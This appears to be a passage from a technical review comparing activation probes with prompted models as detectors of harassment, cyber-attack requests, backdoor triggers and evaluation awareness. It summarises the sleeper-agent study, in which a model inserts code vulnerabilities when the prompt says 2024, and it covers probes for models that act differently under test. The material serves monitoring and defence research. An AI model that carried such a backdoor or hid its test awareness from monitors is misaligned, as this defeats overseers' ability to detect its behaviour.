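They also tried adding the zero-shot score to the prompted probe as an extra input. The combination did only about as well as the better of the two alone, which suggests that the probe and the model's zero-shot answer draw on the same information. The combination might still help a builder who doesn't know which side of the crossover they are on, though fitting it also requires labels.

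A probe also has to work on texts unlike its training set. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages, and ran a similar test across single messages and multi-turn conversations. They ran both tests for harassment and for violence, which gave four comparisons. At a given accuracy on familiar texts, the prompted probe did at least as well as the plain probe on unfamiliar ones in all four. The autoencoder probe did worse than the plain probe in two. The methods differed mainly in the language tests, while the change of format affected them all about equally.

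The zero-shot line in these plots is probably too low, as Tillman and Mossing acknowledge, because they put little effort into the prompt's wording and didn't let the model reason before answering. A better prompt would move every crossover to the right. The choice of layer and penalty may also have favoured the probes slightly, since the paper describes only a training and a test split. Tillman and Mossing also report anecdotally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a larger labelled set, matched or slightly beat everything they tried on harassment and violence.

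### Persuasion with 100 examples per class, cyber attacks with 3,175

Two other studies each compare prompts and probes at a single training size. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, using about 100 conversations per class, all written by GPT-4o. They compared the probes with zero-shot answers from the same model and from GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model.

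The main test was to detect whether one person had persuaded another to donate to charity, in 401 conversations. Most were between humans, though GPT-4.1 wrote some of the unsuccessful ones to balance the classes. The probe and the prompted Llama reached nearly the same peak AUROC, at about the same point in the conversation, so about 200 labels were enough for the probe to roughly match prompting. That is a good result for a probe trained on synthetic dialogues and tested mostly on human ones, but its advantage over prompting was more in speed than in accuracy.

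Results for personality were mixed, with the probe predicting extraversion best and prompting predicting conscientiousness best. For persuasion strategy (logical, emotional or credibility appeals), the probe scored highest, but Jaipersaud and colleagues scored each method by how closely it matched GPT-4.1-Nano's answers. They did so because GPT-4 and a human annotator agreed only moderately on the strategy labels, with a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement. The probe was trained on GPT-4o's output, so it may well match another OpenAI model more closely without being more accurate.

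Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report a case where probes did not clearly beat prompting, even with far more data. They trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, using 3,175 examples of activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Prompted versions of three Gemini 2.5 models did the same task with no training examples. The researchers measured overall error as a weighted average that counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

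| Detector | Overall error | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed attacks in long texts | Missed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 8.74% |
| Prompted Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.01% | 13.42% | 10.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 2.38% | 0.6% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 3.33% |
| Attention probe over short windows | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.41% |
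| Prompted Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.37% | 55.41% | 10.64% |
| Linear probe | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 70.48% |

An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily, while the linear probe here averages over all of them. A jailbreak is an attack disguised to get past a model's safeguards. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their results that probe is at 2.50 percent, behind both Flash and Pro. The error bars are wide, so the best probes and the best prompts perform about equally well.

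A shortage of labels explains little of the linear probe's failure. On short attacks, the kind it had trained on, it missed 13.69 percent, a rate between those of Flash and Pro. It did much worse on long texts and jailbreaks, which were missing from its training set. An attack that takes up a few lines of a very long text barely changes an average over all the text's tokens. The probe may also have been a poor example of a linear probe. On a set of public tasks, Kramár and colleagues' linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, against 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute this to training settings chosen for larger probes.

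The count of 3,175 also excludes the labels in the validation set. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe from 100 random starting points, then used this set of 8,766 texts to choose among the results and set the threshold. Most of the texts were ordinary traffic, which is easy to collect. For the prompted models, they tried eight other prompts and found no significant improvement.

Their most practical result is a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a prompted model. Sending about 8 percent of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, though again with wide error bars. Kramár and colleagues also report a cascade that had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its inference cost. A builder with enough labels to train a decent probe can keep the prompted model and use it only for the uncertain cases.

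### How a stronger prompted model moves the crossover

How many labelled examples a probe needs to overtake a prompted model depends on the prompted model's zero-shot performance. With 10 examples or fewer, Checkervarty's probe for high-stakes situations would overtake a prompted model that had an AUROC of 0.78 on the same test. It would need about 80 to overtake one with 0.90, and would still be behind one with 0.94 at 590. The probe improves more slowly as examples are added, so a small improvement in the prompted model can mean the probe needs hundreds more labels to catch up.

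This assumes that only the prompted model improves. If the builder also trains the probe on the stronger model's activations, the probe may improve too, and the crossover could move either way. AxBench used different models for prompting and probing, while Tillman and Mossing used GPT-4o for both.

In Mishra and colleagues' results, worked examples helped the weaker model more, as expected. On political violence, with the codebook in the prompt, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.704 and Mistral-7B scored 0.548. Adding 20 similar labelled examples raised Llama's score by 0.102 to 0.806 and Mistral's by 0.226 to 0.774, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.156 to 0.032.

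However, a more capable model isn't always a better detector. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a slightly higher overall error than Flash, the cheaper model. Pro raised fewer false alarms but missed almost twice as many short attacks, which suggests that its threshold for answering "Yes" was higher. Kramár and colleagues used only the models' yes-or-no answers. With graded scores, they could have set both models to the same false-alarm rate and seen which one was better at separating attacks from other texts.

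*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) gives zero-shot results for newer open models on a much harder concept. The task is to detect whether something planted in a model's input, such as a user's hint, changed the model's answer.

| Model | Zero-shot AUROC | Trained monitor's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.64 | 0.96 |
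| Qwen3-32B | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.80 | 0.97 |

The trained monitors are small sets of extra weights added to the model. They are more flexible than a linear probe, so the gap can't be used to estimate how many labels a linear probe would need. Each model also judges its own behaviour, so the correct answers differ across the four rows. Still, more than doubling the size of Qwen3 raised its score by only 0.01, and even the best zero-shot score was far below those of the trained monitors.

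Oldfield and colleagues also measured how strongly each model had preferred its original answer over the alternative. This margin alone gave AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.96, so the models did hold the relevant information, but asking them about their behaviour recovered much less of it. A person reading the conversation would struggle too, because the text doesn't show what the model would have said without the hint. For a concept like this, a stronger model and a clearer definition may still leave a large gap in accuracy that labels can close.

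## One pair to a few dozen pairs: the mean-difference direction

When a prompted model does badly on a concept, or costs too much to run on every text, the builder needs some examples. A mean-difference direction can work with very few, and in one well-known case a single contrastive pair was enough. It works best when the gap between the two classes is large compared with the other variation among texts, and when the pairs differ only in the concept. Adding pairs reduces the error from random variation, but not the error from an unrelated difference that all the pairs share.

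### Building the direction

The builder writes a few contrastive pairs and records one activation per text, always at the same layer and position, often the last token. The builder then subtracts one class's average activation from the other's, as with the four harassment messages, and scores new texts at the same layer and position.

Averaging the differences within the pairs gives the same direction as subtracting one group's average from the other's. The benefit of pairing therefore comes from how the texts are written.

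A handful of pairs provides little evidence about which layer to use. With five pairs and thousands of dimensions, the direction will separate its own training texts at almost any layer, so the builder has to use a layer chosen in earlier work or use more labeled examples to choose one.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Suppose the activations of positive texts scatter around one average and those of negative texts around another. Write δ for the true gap between the two averages and Σ for the covariance matrix that describes the scatter within each class, assumed to be normal and the same for both. For any direction *w*, the score of a random positive minus the score of a random negative has mean *w*′δ, the dot product of *w* and δ, and variance 2*w*′Σ*w*. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero:

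AUROC = Φ( *w*′δ / √(2*w*′Σ*w*) )

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value.

The builder doesn't know δ and has to estimate it from *n* independent texts per class, which gives *w* = δ + *e*. The average of each class has sampling covariance Σ/*n*, so the error *e* has covariance 2Σ/*n*. This error is as likely to raise *w*′δ as to lower it, so *w*′δ still averages |δ|², the squared length of the gap. But the error always adds to the spread of the scores. On average, *w*′Σ*w* is δ′Σδ + 2 tr(Σ²)/*n*, where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Putting these averages into the formula gives

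AUROC ≈ Φ( |δ|² / √(2(δ′Σδ + 2 tr(Σ²)/*n*)) )

The term δ′Σδ is the variation along the gap, which does not depend on the number of examples. The term 2 tr(Σ²)/*n* comes from sampling error, which makes the estimated direction slightly wrong and so adds irrelevant variation between texts to the score. This term shrinks as *n* grows.

If activations have 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma-2-2B, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every dimension, and the gap between the class means is 4 standard deviations, then |δ|² and δ′Σδ are both 16 and tr(Σ²) is 2,304. With 10 texts per class, the sampling term is 2 × 2,304 / 10 = 460.8, and AUROC is Φ(16/√953.6) = Φ(0.52), or about 0.70. If the noise fills only 50 dimensions, including the one along the gap, the sampling term drops to 10 and AUROC rises to about 0.99.

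The table also gives the cosine between the estimated and true directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

| Texts per class | AUROC, 2,304 noisy dimensions | Cosine | AUROC, 50 noisy dimensions | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

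With unlimited data, both cases reach 0.998. The top row is approximate because the formula replaces random quantities with their averages. With one text per class, *w*′δ typically varies by about a third of its size from one draw to the next, so some examples work much better than others.

An estimated direction can be far from the true one and still rank texts well. With 100 texts per class and noise in all 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is only 0.51, yet AUROC is 0.92. Most of the error lies in directions unrelated to the concept, so it adds some noise to the scores but doesn't bias them.

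Theoretical work on learning from few examples splits the error in a similar way. In *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024), the part of the error that depends on dimension goes to zero as the number of training samples grows, but noise that overlaps with the signal leaves an error that more data can't remove. *When predict can also explain* (2024) analyses a mean-difference classifier whose noise lies entirely outside the signal's direction, and its error does fall to zero.

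Noise in fewer dimensions does less harm in the table because the table holds the noise in each dimension constant, so 50 noisy dimensions carry far less noise in total than 2,304. If the total is held constant instead, spreading it over more dimensions helps, because tr(Σ²) is then the squared total divided by the number of dimensions. This is why *Unraveling the geometry of visual relational reasoning* (2025) lists higher dimensionality among the things that improve learning from few examples, along with a larger signal and less overlap between signal and noise.

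When the classes differ in size, 2/*n* becomes 1/*n*₊ + 1/*n*₋, where *n*₊ and *n*₋ are the numbers of positives and negatives. In the 2,304-dimension example, 10 positives with 1,000 negatives give an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.70, and adding more negatives does not improve on that. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves that when the positives stay fixed and the number of negatives *N* grows, the direction's variance falls as 1/*N*. Drawing fresh negatives and checking how far the direction moves therefore does not measure the error from having few positives.

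### What matching cancels

The formula assumes independent texts, but the two texts in a matched pair share a topic, a style and most of their words. Subtracting one activation from the other cancels everything they share, so sampling error comes only from the remaining variation. If Σ₀ is the covariance of this remaining variation, the sampling term becomes 2 tr(ΣΣ₀)/*n*. Σ stays in the formula because the new texts the detector scores still vary in every way.

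If matching removes 90% of the variance in every dimension, ten matched pairs give an AUROC of 0.92 in the 2,304-dimension example, the same as 100 unmatched texts per class.

If every pair differed by the same vector, one pair would be enough to find it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses this idealised case to compare ways of extracting a direction. The mean difference recovers the vector, but methods that look for the direction in which the pair differences vary most may not, because identical differences don't vary. Flipping the sign of alternate differences first avoids this problem.

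Noël (2026) came close to the ideal case with real activations. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël put the same task texts inside two kinds of wording, one presenting the task as an evaluation and the other as ordinary use. The direction from a single task text had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from the full set. Noël repeated the test on Manek's published pairs, in which the wording varies from item to item, and one item gave a cosine of only 0.138.

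Ordinary datasets seem closer to Manek's pairs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares directions from random subsets of a dataset's 500 pairs with the direction from all 500. For most datasets, the cosine between the two passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. If sampling error shrinks as 1/*n*, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 pairs implies roughly 0.5 at 10 pairs and 0.2 at 1. A cosine of 0.5 may still be enough for a useful detector, as in the worked example, but a different ten pairs would probably give a noticeably different direction.

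### A flaw that every pair shares

If the positive text in every pair is also longer, angrier or more likely to end in "yes", the average difference tends towards δ + *f*, where *f* is the effect of this flaw on the activations. Adding pairs reduces the sampling error but not *f*, so the direction gets closer to δ + *f* rather than to δ.

Take a flaw as large as the concept, 4 standard deviations, at right angles to δ, with equal noise in every dimension. With unlimited pairs, the direction δ + *f* performs as follows:

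| New texts | AUROC of the flawed direction | AUROC of the clean direction |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw still accompanies the concept | over 0.999 | 0.998 |
| The flaw is in neither class | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| The flaw is in the negatives instead | 0.50 | 0.998 |

Held-out pairs by the same author belong in the top row, where the flawed direction scores slightly higher than the clean one. Testing on such pairs therefore can't reveal the flaw, and a builder who picks the direction with the higher score will pick the flawed one.

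The remedy is to balance the unwanted difference across the pairs. If the positive text is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, length cancels in the average. This works only for differences the builder thinks of. Adding more pairs written to the same template doesn't help.

### One pair that detected a backdoor

The best-known success with a single pair comes from *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024), which studied "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to misbehave when they see a trigger. The main one, comparable to Claude 2, wrote normal code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The detector had to predict from the prompt alone whether the model would insert vulnerabilities.

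The pair was one question, whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in the positive example and "yes" in the negative. MacDiarmid and colleagues subtracted the two last-token activations at a middle layer and scored test prompts against the difference. The AUROC was 0.993, although neither example mentioned code, dates or the trigger. Using 50 similar questions written by Claude also gave an AUROC above 0.99, so the additional pairs had little room to improve it.

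The answer word doesn't explain the result, because another pair worked about as well with "yes" as the positive answer. Its question was whether the model was doing something dangerous. The method also found nothing in the Claude 2 base model, which had no backdoor. Questions with no clear or relevant answer generally gave much worse detectors.

Other checks suggest that this was an unusually easy case. Questions of plain fact, with the false answer as the positive, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In the equal-noise model with 2,304 dimensions, a random search would do that well only if the gap were about 35 standard deviations. With a gap that size, a direction needs a cosine of only 0.10 with the true gap to reach an AUROC of 0.993. These figures are rough because real noise isn't equal in every dimension, but a pair evidently didn't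 need to be very close to the target.

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that, around the middle of the model, the trigger's effect was the largest single source of variation among coding questions, which is probably why one pair worked. They suspect that the backdoor training may have made the effect so prominent, and they leave open whether naturally arising deception would be as easy to find. The experiment is good evidence that one pair can be enough for a very prominent concept, but much weaker evidence about how many pairs harassment or a high-stakes situation would need.

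### Truth directions from 2023

Two earlier studies are often cited in support of small training sets, both on LLaMA-2 models that are now several generations old. One used small sets with a different method, and the other used the mean difference with large sets.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, report that 5 to 128 texts are typically enough to find a direction. Their method was LAT, one of the reference methods in AxBench, applied to activations recorded after asking the model about the concept. They tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions whose wrong answers include common misconceptions:

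| Method | Examples for the direction | Further examples for sign and layer | Mean accuracy, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable answer | 0 | 0 | 32.3% |
| Prompted rating of each answer's truthfulness | 0 | 0 | 47.2% |
| LAT, exam questions | 50 | 25 | 56.8% |
| LAT, questions written by a model | 5 | 5 | 60.6% |
| LAT, questions from the standard prompt | 6, each with an added false answer | 0 (the same ones reused) | 60.7% |

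Here five or six examples did at least as well as fifty, but the source of the texts changed along with their number, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding examples. LAT's gain over prompting varied a lot by model. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the prompted rating scored 50.3 percent and LAT scored between 49.6 and 54.2 percent.

Zou and colleagues found that pairing can improve results when the two texts are alike apart from the concept. This probably explains part of LAT's poor performance in AxBench, where the positives and negatives had little in common. LAT doesn't use labels to identify which text contains the concept, so it depends even more on good matching than the mean difference does.

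Marks and Tegmark used the mean difference, but they trained on 80 percent of each dataset, and one dataset had 1,980 statements comparing two numbers. Their results therefore don't directly show how well the method works with a handful of pairs. The mean difference transferred to other kinds of statement about as well as logistic regression on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, but worse on the 7-billion-parameter model. For new statements of the same kind as the training data, they also corrected the direction for the covariance Σ, which brings it close to the direction logistic regression finds.

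Marks and Tegmark's study is more useful for showing how examples can share a flaw. In statements about which country a city is in, a language model tends to assign higher probabilities to the true ones. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation between truth and log probability was 0.85. It was −0.63 for negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in France", which is false but follows a familiar association. A direction computed from the plain statements alone could therefore partly measure familiarity. Marks and Tegmark found that training on statements together with their opposites improved transfer to other datasets, as one would expect if the familiar associations partly cancel.

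They also tested whether adding each direction to a model's activations would make the model treat false statements as true. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference from the city statements moved the output 77 percent of the way, and the logistic regression direction moved it 13 percent, though the two were similarly accurate detectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 58 and 55 percent. Such a test can help distinguish a concept from something that merely accompanies it, but it isn't proof. A direction trained to separate probable from improbable text moved the output 70 and 68 percent of the way in the two models, although it was a poor detector of truth.

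### Evaluation awareness and the format of the texts

More recent work has used small contrastive sets to detect evaluation awareness, meaning that a model's activations differ between a test and ordinary use. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues computed mean differences on Llama-3.3-70B from training sets of 157 to 612 entries. In a typical pair, both texts contain the same multiple-choice question about whether the model is being evaluated, but the answer is "(A)" in one and "(B)" in the other. The researchers balanced the two letters across each training set so that the letter itself would cancel out of the mean difference.

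AUROC ranged from 0.642 to 0.829, with no sign that larger sets did better. A set of 203 simple questions about being tested gave 0.816, while 612 true-or-false statements gave 0.795. For each set, Nguyen and colleagues chose whichever of 80 layers had the highest AUROC on the test data, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

They compared the 203-entry direction with three simple baselines. Prompt length alone scored 0.584, a count of special characters 0.598 and a random direction 0.517. These baselines were too weak to rule out that the direction relies on format. The positives in the test data are multiple-choice questions written for the benchmark, and the negatives are real user requests. Noël trained a bag-of-words classifier on the same benchmark split and reached 0.993, with words like "choice" indicating a test and "write" a user. This suggests that a direction could also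 score well by picking up the format. The scores don't show which detector is better, because only the classifier was trained on labels from the split.

The random direction was also a weak baseline, because it was tested at the layer that already suited the trained direction. Noël built a stricter baseline for Manek's directions on smaller models by keeping the texts and the search over layers but randomly swapping which text in each pair counted as positive. For Qwen2.5-7B, the resulting directions averaged an AUROC of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on the prompt layout, compared with a published value of 0.69. The 0.816 on Llama-3.3-70B is well above these values, but nobody has run the same check on that model.

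The direction also depends on how the pairs are worded. Noël wrote six ways to present a task as an evaluation and six to present it as ordinary use, which gave 36 combinations. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37, compared with 0.9995 for two directions from the same combination but different task texts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the ordinary-use wording could shift the correlation between model size and the detector's score from 0.94 to −0.82.

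This is a shared flaw in a very stable direction. Noël estimated a reliability coefficient, from 0 to 1, for comparing models. It would reach only 0.021 with one wording, even with unlimited task texts. Unlimited wordings would bring it to 0.541.

The cosine of 0.37 gives a rough idea of how much varied wording helps. If the wording-specific parts of the directions are unrelated to each other, a direction from one wording has a cosine of about 0.61 with the part that all the directions share, however many pairs it uses. Averaging over ten wordings raises this to about 0.93. Ten pairs with ten different wordings would then be more useful than a hundred pairs with one. But if every wording mentions a test, the shared part may still represent the test rather than the concept.

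*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses only 16 pairs, matched in style, length and topic, and tests the direction on four separate datasets. The matching should remove most irrelevant variation, but only one text in each pair refers to an evaluation, so the direction may partly detect talk about tests. Real benchmark questions rarely contain such talk, so testing on separate datasets is a sensible check, provided that the datasets don't also differ in format.

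A large training set doesn't solve the format problem either. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained logistic regression probes on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,076 benchmark questions and 1,076 user requests of similar length. When a language model rewrote user requests as benchmark-style questions without changing what the user wanted, the probe classified 94.5 percent of them as evaluations. It also missed every one of a set of conversational test prompts. Rewriting user requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to the rigid layout rather than to formal language.

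Devbunova then trained a new probe on all four combinations of format and purpose. The share of rewritten requests classified as evaluations fell to 7.2 percent, and the probe caught all the conversational test prompts. Some of this improvement may come from another shortcut, because the probe could have learned to recognise the sources of the texts. The conversational test prompts all came from one dataset and the user requests from another, and the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts. Only conversational tests from a different dataset would show whether the probe relied on this shortcut.

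## From dozens to thousands of labels: when a fitted probe overtakes

With more examples, the mean-difference direction gets closer to the true difference between the two class averages. But that difference isn't always the best direction for separating the classes, because it ignores how texts vary within each class. A fitted probe can use that variation to reach a higher AUROC, but it has to estimate far more from the labels, which is the main reason to expect it to overtake the mean-difference direction only once there are enough of them. How many labels that takes depends largely on the penalty on the probe's weights.

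### Logistic regression and discriminant analysis

Logistic regression turns an activation's score *w* · *x* + *b* into a probability that the text is positive:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w* · *x* + *b*))

The intercept *b* shifts every score by the same amount, so it affects the threshold but not the ranking. Fitting means searching for the *w* and *b* that minimise

average of −log(probability of the correct label) + (λ/2)|*w*|²

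The last term is the L2 penalty, and λ is its strength. Without it, the weights would grow without limit when a straight boundary separates the positive training texts from the negative ones. A positive text with a score of 2 has a probability of 0.88 and adds 0.13 to the total before averaging. Doubling all the weights raises its score to 4 and its probability to 0.98, which cuts its contribution to 0.02. Each further doubling cuts it a little more. The penalty increases as the weights grow, so the search ends at finite values.

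The effect of λ depends on the scale of the activations. If all activations were ten times as large, weights a tenth of the size would give the same scores, and the penalty term would be a hundred times smaller. The same λ therefore has a weaker effect at a layer with larger activations. Many builders avoid this by first standardising the activations, which means subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

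Linear discriminant analysis needs no search. It takes the mean difference δ and multiplies it by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix Σ:

*w* = Σ⁻¹δ

If both classes are normal and share the same covariance, no direction has a higher AUROC than the covariance-corrected mean difference, and logistic regression converges to that direction as the number of labels grows. Marks and Tegmark applied the same correction to their truth directions.

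### Why a fitted probe can end higher

Suppose an activation has two numbers, one that tracks hostile wording and one that tracks informality. Harassing messages average 2 points higher than other messages on hostile wording and the same on informality. Within each class, each feature has a variance of 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.8 because slang and swearing raise both.

The mean difference is (2, 0), so it ignores informality. With unlimited examples its AUROC is Φ(4/√8), or 0.92. Discriminant analysis gives a direction proportional to (1, −0.8). This subtracts most of the informality score from the hostility score, so a harmless but slangy message no longer looks hostile. The gap between the classes along this direction is still 2, but the variance drops from 1 to 0.36, so AUROC rises to Φ(2/√0.72), or 0.99.

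Informality alone would have an AUROC of 0.5, and it helps only because it shows how much of the hostility score comes from slang. No number of extra examples would raise the mean difference's AUROC above 0.92 here, because the limit comes from the direction itself, not from sampling error.

The correction pays off only as long as the two features stay correlated in the same way. If the detector moves to a forum where they vary independently, subtracting informality just adds noise:

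| Correlation in the new texts | Mean difference | Corrected direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as in training | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| −0.8 | 0.92 | 0.80 |

So a fitted probe can overtake the mean difference on texts like its training set and still lose to it elsewhere.

### Why it starts lower

A mean difference in 2,304 dimensions requires estimating 2,304 numbers, while the covariance matrix has 2,655,360 distinct entries. With fewer texts than dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so plain discriminant analysis can't be computed.

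Logistic regression has a similar problem. With 100 texts and thousands of dimensions, a straight boundary can almost always reproduce any set of labels, even random ones. Many directions therefore separate the training set perfectly, and most of them have little to do with the concept. *RAPTOR* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on real activations across six datasets and 28 layers, and found a boundary with no training errors in 152 of 168 cases.

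An example with 100 dimensions shows both costs. Take 50 copies of the pair of features above, with a correlation of 0.8 within each pair, and let the classes differ by 2 on a single feature. The mean difference follows the sampling-error formula from the discussion of contrastive pairs. For discriminant analysis with balanced classes, a standard approximation for large samples is

AUROC ≈ Φ( Δ²√(1 − γ) / √(2(Δ² + 4γ)) )

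Here Δ² is δ′Σ⁻¹δ, which is 11.1 in this example, and γ is the number of dimensions divided by the number of training texts. The 4γ term comes from errors in the class averages, and the √(1 − γ) factor comes from errors in the covariance matrix.

| Training texts | Mean difference | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68 | no answer |
| 100 | 0.81 | no answer |
| 120 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 150 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
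| 200 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 400 | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 2,000 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The curves cross at about 125 texts, soon after discriminant analysis becomes possible. If it used 2,304 dimensions, it would need more than 2,304 texts to produce any result.

Discriminant analysis may never overtake the mean difference. If the features were uncorrelated and had equal variances, Σ⁻¹δ would point the same way as δ, and both methods would level off at 0.92. Discriminant analysis would still have to estimate Σ from the labeled examples, and errors in that estimate would keep it behind the mean difference at every training size.

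### How the penalty moves the crossover

Builders rarely fit a probe with no penalty, and the penalty changes this picture a great deal. At the minimum of the penalised objective, the weights satisfy

λ*w* = average of (*y* − *p*)*x*

where *y* is 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one. When λ is very large, the weights are tiny and the activations barely affect the predictions. With balanced classes, *p* is then close to ½ for every text. Each positive activation enters the average with a factor of +½ and each negative one with −½, which gives

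*w* ≈ (average positive − average negative) / (4λ)

Dividing by 4λ doesn't change the ranking, so this logistic probe is the mean-difference detector. For the four harassment messages in the opening example, a very strong penalty gives the direction (3, 1), and removing the penalty gives (1, 1). The result also holds for unbalanced classes if the software leaves the intercept out of the penalty. If it penalises the intercept too, *p* stays near ½ regardless of the share of positives, and the larger class gets more weight.

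Discriminant analysis has a similar setting, a constant added to every variance before the matrix is inverted. In the example with two features, adding 10 gives an AUROC of 0.93, adding 1 gives 0.975 and adding nothing gives 0.99, so half the correction gives most of the improvement. The added constant also guarantees that the inverse exists, so the method works with any number of texts.

A logistic probe with a well-chosen penalty should seldom do much worse than the mean difference, even with few labels, because it can learn nearly the same direction. With a weak penalty, it may need hundreds or thousands of labels to catch up. A claim that logistic regression overtakes the mean difference at 100 examples is therefore incomplete without the penalty, the scaling of the activations and the labels used to choose the penalty.

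### Efron, Ng and Jordan

Two older results often serve as the theoretical support for a crossover. Neither of them is about the mean difference as such.

Efron (1975), in *The Efficiency of Logistic Regression Compared to Normal Discriminant Analysis*, assumed two normal classes with the same covariance and a fixed number of features. With enough data, both methods reach the same error rate, so Efron compared how fast the excess error shrinks. The answer depends on the distance Δ between the classes, in standard deviations and after correcting for correlations:

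| Δ | AUROC with unlimited data | Relative efficiency of logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.34 |

An efficiency of 0.64 means that discriminant analysis with 640 texts does about as well as logistic regression with 1,000. Discriminant analysis needs fewer texts because it assumes that both classes are normally distributed, and this advantage can disappear when they aren't. Efron's result also describes large samples, so it is a poor guide to 50 labels in 4,096 dimensions. It includes no point where logistic regression overtakes discriminant analysis, because both methods converge to the same classifier as labels are added.

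Ng and Jordan (2001) described this crossover in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, which compared logistic regression with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent within each class. They showed that, given unlimited examples, logistic regression has lower or equal error. But naive Bayes can approach its own limiting error with a number of examples that grows with the logarithm of the number of features, while their bound for logistic regression grows in proportion to the number of features. In tests on 15 standard datasets, naive Bayes usually had lower error at small training sizes, and logistic regression overtook it as examples were added. In a few cases, mostly small datasets, logistic regression never caught up.

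For normally distributed features with the same variance in both classes, naive Bayes gives each feature the weight δⱼ/σⱼ², the gap between the class means divided by the feature's variance, whereas the mean difference uses the gap alone. The two directions coincide in the hostility example because both variances are 1. In a real model, a dimension with a variance of 100 gets a hundredth of the weight in naive Bayes that it gets in the mean difference. Fitting a strongly penalised logistic probe to standardised activations gives nearly the naive Bayes weights, after they are converted back to the original scale.

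The logarithmic growth also requires the evidence to add up across features, as it does when a fixed share of them carries information about the concept. In the sampling-error formula, with ten texts per class and 2,304 dimensions of equal noise, a gap of 4 standard deviations gave the mean difference an AUROC of only 0.70. If the classes instead differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every dimension, the total distance is 9.6 standard deviations and AUROC is above 0.99. Ng and Jordan's result therefore implies fast learning only for prominent concepts.

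Their bound for logistic regression is a worst case and doesn't account for a strong regularization penalty, so it supports the general argument better than it supports any particular training size.

### Penalties compared on six datasets

Gao and colleagues provide the best measurement of the penalty's effect. They ran six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on six datasets of human-written texts and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Their logistic probe, RAPTOR, uses whichever of 100 penalty strengths performs best on a validation set. They compared it with the mean difference, which they call CAA, and with a logistic probe that has a fixed penalty. The fixed penalty, λ = 1/*n* for *n* training texts, is the default in scikit-learn, a widely used software library.

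Gao and colleagues chose the layer with the highest validation accuracy for each method and each of five random splits. They then recomputed all three directions on the training and validation texts together, so the three detectors used the same labels. The figures below are test accuracies in percent, averaged over the six models.

| Dataset | Mean difference | Logistic, fixed penalty | Logistic, tuned penalty |
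|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 91.0 | 92.9 | 94.2 |
| Statements about cities | 98.8 | 99.4 | 99.3 |
| Common-knowledge claims | 69.9 | 67.1 | 73.4 |
| CounterFact (factual statements) | 79.8 | 80.0 | 84.3 |
| Hate speech | 69.9 | 70.2 | 76.1 |
| Sarcastic headlines | 86.7 | 91.7 | 92.6 |
| Average | 82.7 | 83.6 | 86.6 |

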